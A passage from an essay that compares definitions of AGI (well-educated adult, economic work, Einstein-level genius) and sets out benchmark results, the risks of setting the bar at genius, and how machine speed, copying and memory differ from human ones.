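Other definitions of AGI require very different levels of human ability. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research (2025)* lists one that requires a machine to be better than "the smartest humans" at every cognitive skill. At the other extreme, Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compares the language models of 2023 with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but already general-purpose. Morris and colleagues reply that generality isn't enough if the answers are often wrong.

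Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They base their test on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which places *g* above a set of broad abilities and many narrow ones. The test covers ten domains, each worth 10 per cent of the score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for reasoning, and zero for storing new long-term memories.

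A total can hide a zero like that. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 per cent overall and no memory storage would have a form of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI (2025)* deals with this by changing the type of average. If *x*₁ to *x*₁₀ are the ten scores as fractions of full marks, the general form is

score = [(*x*₁ᵖ + *x*₂ᵖ + … + *x*₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57 per cent. With *p* = ½ it gets 49 per cent, and as *p* approaches zero its score falls to zero, because it scores zero in one domain. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment (2026)* similarly concludes that the systems in the 2025 study fail the well-educated-adult standard, because that standard requires parity in every domain.

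Darwin might also have failed the standard. If he was right that he was poor at mathematics and had a poor memory, he would have lost marks in two of the ten domains. The standard measures breadth and gives no marks for founding a theory.

Morris and colleagues measure breadth separately from depth, which they divide into five levels of performance: Emerging, Competent, Expert, Exceptional and Superhuman. A Competent system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an Expert system reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and an Exceptional system reaches the 99th. For English writing, the comparison includes only people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system must reach a given level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. A landmark discovery is therefore evidence of great depth in one area, but it does not show whether the system is general.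 According to *Defining AI Agents (2026)*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that Morris and colleagues class every system as either narrow or general, and think that breadth should also have five levels.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI uses AGI to mean systems that work with a high degree of autonomy and do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues object that some intelligent activities have no clear price. Newton's tract on fluxions, which he didn't publish, would not have counted under this definition. Hendrycks and colleagues add that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can earn billions, so income is a poor sign of generality.

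The Remote Labor Index directly measures how well machines do paid work. According to The Decoder, it has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. Human graders compare the machine's work with a professional's. The best system succeeded on 6 of the 240 projects, or 2.5 per cent, in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8 per cent in July 2026, and Anthropic put Fable 5.2 at 41.3 per cent, or about 99 projects, in November.

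Even a machine's score on "economically valuable work" depends on who picks the jobs. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 professional tasks from 55 sub-industries, and GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6 per cent of them, twice its rate on the Remote Labor Index. Ng proposes a test with no fixed list of jobs. A judge designs several days of remote work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, and the machine must do as well as a skilled person. The machine's makers can't prepare it for the job because they don't know what the job will be.

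| Definition of AGI | Human level | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Whole human range | The best people in every field | Falls short |
| First two tiers of evidence | Ordinary people and experts | Passes |
| Well-educated adult | Proficiency in all ten domains | Falls short if it still can't store lasting memories |
| Competent level | Median skilled adult on most tasks | Depends on the choice of tasks |
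| Economically valuable work | Better than people at most paid work | Falls short on both sets of jobs |

Most of the disagreement in the table is about which humans and which tasks to use, and more facts about Astra would not resolve it. Google DeepMind itself uses more than one standard. Its chief executive uses Einstein, while Burnell and colleagues use a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.

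### Practical risks of a bar set at genius

Someone who expects AI to become dangerous when it reaches AGI, and who uses Einstein as the test for AGI, will expect the danger too late. In February 2026 Hassabis predicted that AGI would probably arrive some time after 2030, according to Asia Business Daily. Ten months later the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, and no model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

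The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But the network had no planted weakness, and both models did original security research to get in, which didn't require a new theory of physics. Hendrycks and colleagues say AI that can conduct cyberwarfare or engineer a pandemic could arrive before AGI. Morris and colleagues warn that the order in which a system gains skills affects safety, for instance if it learns chemical engineering before it can reason well about ethics.

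The same delay can affect people planning for changes in work. Success on the freelance projects rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in 13 months, while no machine came close to AGI by Hassabis's standard. His definition doesn't commit him to ignoring any of this, but it is a mistake to use a definition of AGI to decide when to respond to everything AI might do.

A single triumph can also make people trust a system too much. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described the "halo effect": army officers who rated a man highly for one quality tended to rate him highly for the rest, more consistently than seemed realistic. The effect also misleads people about geniuses. Newton's brilliance in physics did not stop him from losing a large sum in the South Sea Bubble of 1720. The error can be larger with machines, because a brilliant proof is weaker evidence that a machine can do simple things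 than that a person can. Routine work also depends on typical performance. A system that gets each step of a 20-step job right 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, completes the whole job without a mistake only 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰).

Another problem with human names is that they suggest machines work as people do. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described the powerful AI he expected as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He wrote that such a system could run as millions of copies, at 10 to 100 times human speed. Without those details, the phrase brings to mind a population of Einsteins, which is misleading about speed, copying and memory.

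A machine's speed depends heavily on the job. Fable 5.2 needed only 30 hours for the Fermat proof, but *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that it averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on a set of standard tests. It took more than four minutes to produce its first word, and it generated 275 million tokens over the whole set, roughly as much text as two thousand books. A hospital that needed an answer in ten seconds would find it slower than the word "genius" implies.

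Copying makes a rare ability common. Nobody could make another Einstein when he died, but once one copy of a model can break into a network, every copy can. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost in the institute's test was $168, so a thousand similar attempts would cost about $168,000. But a million copies are less useful for discovery than a million different people, because the copies tend to miss the same things. If one copy misses the equivalence principle, the others may well miss it too.

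Current models differ most from humans in memory. Kantrowitz compared their memory to a goldfish's, because they can look things up but aren't lastingly changed by what they find, and Hassabis agreed that nobody had yet solved this problem. Engineers compensate by giving models long documents to reread. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say they create an illusion of generality. That seems too harsh, because Darwin also relied on dozens of portfolios of notes. But eight years of dissecting barnacles also made him a better naturalist, whereas a model that rereads notes doesn't itself improve.

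### One test among several

The best reason to keep geniuses as a benchmark is that ordinary tests can't measure ability at that level. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing a machine with a sample of adults and reporting its percentile in each of ten faculties. If one adult in a million makes a landmark discovery, a sample of 10,000 has about a 1 per cent chance of including at least one such person. A machine at the 99th percentile in every faculty could therefore be far worse than Einstein at creating new theories. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample will capture the full range of human ability.

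They also leave creativity out of their ten faculties, because experts disagree about how to define and judge it. Instead they measure related abilities, such as switching between ways of thinking. These abilities may predict great discoveries, but nobody will know without comparing them with actual discoveries. A machine that could found new theories would also matter enormously, even if it could do nothing else.

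A high bar for AGI also protects against claims that rely on a conveniently low one. Altman told Kantrowitz that he wished everyone could agree that AI had already passed AGI, and Hassabis answered that the term should not become a marketing tool. Ng describes students who avoid certain subjects, and chief executives who misjudge investments, because companies have led them to think that AGI is imminent. If the bar were a new theory of gravity that makes correct predictions, nobody could easily claim that a routine product had met it.

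To be useful, the test should count discoveries in several unrelated fields and record the number of attempts. With the illustrative figures given earlier, a first pass raises an observer's confidence that a machine has general intelligence from 20 to 83 per cent, and a second pass in an unrelated field would raise it to 99 per cent. If both discoveries were in gravitational physics, the second would add much less, because the same narrow method might have produced both.
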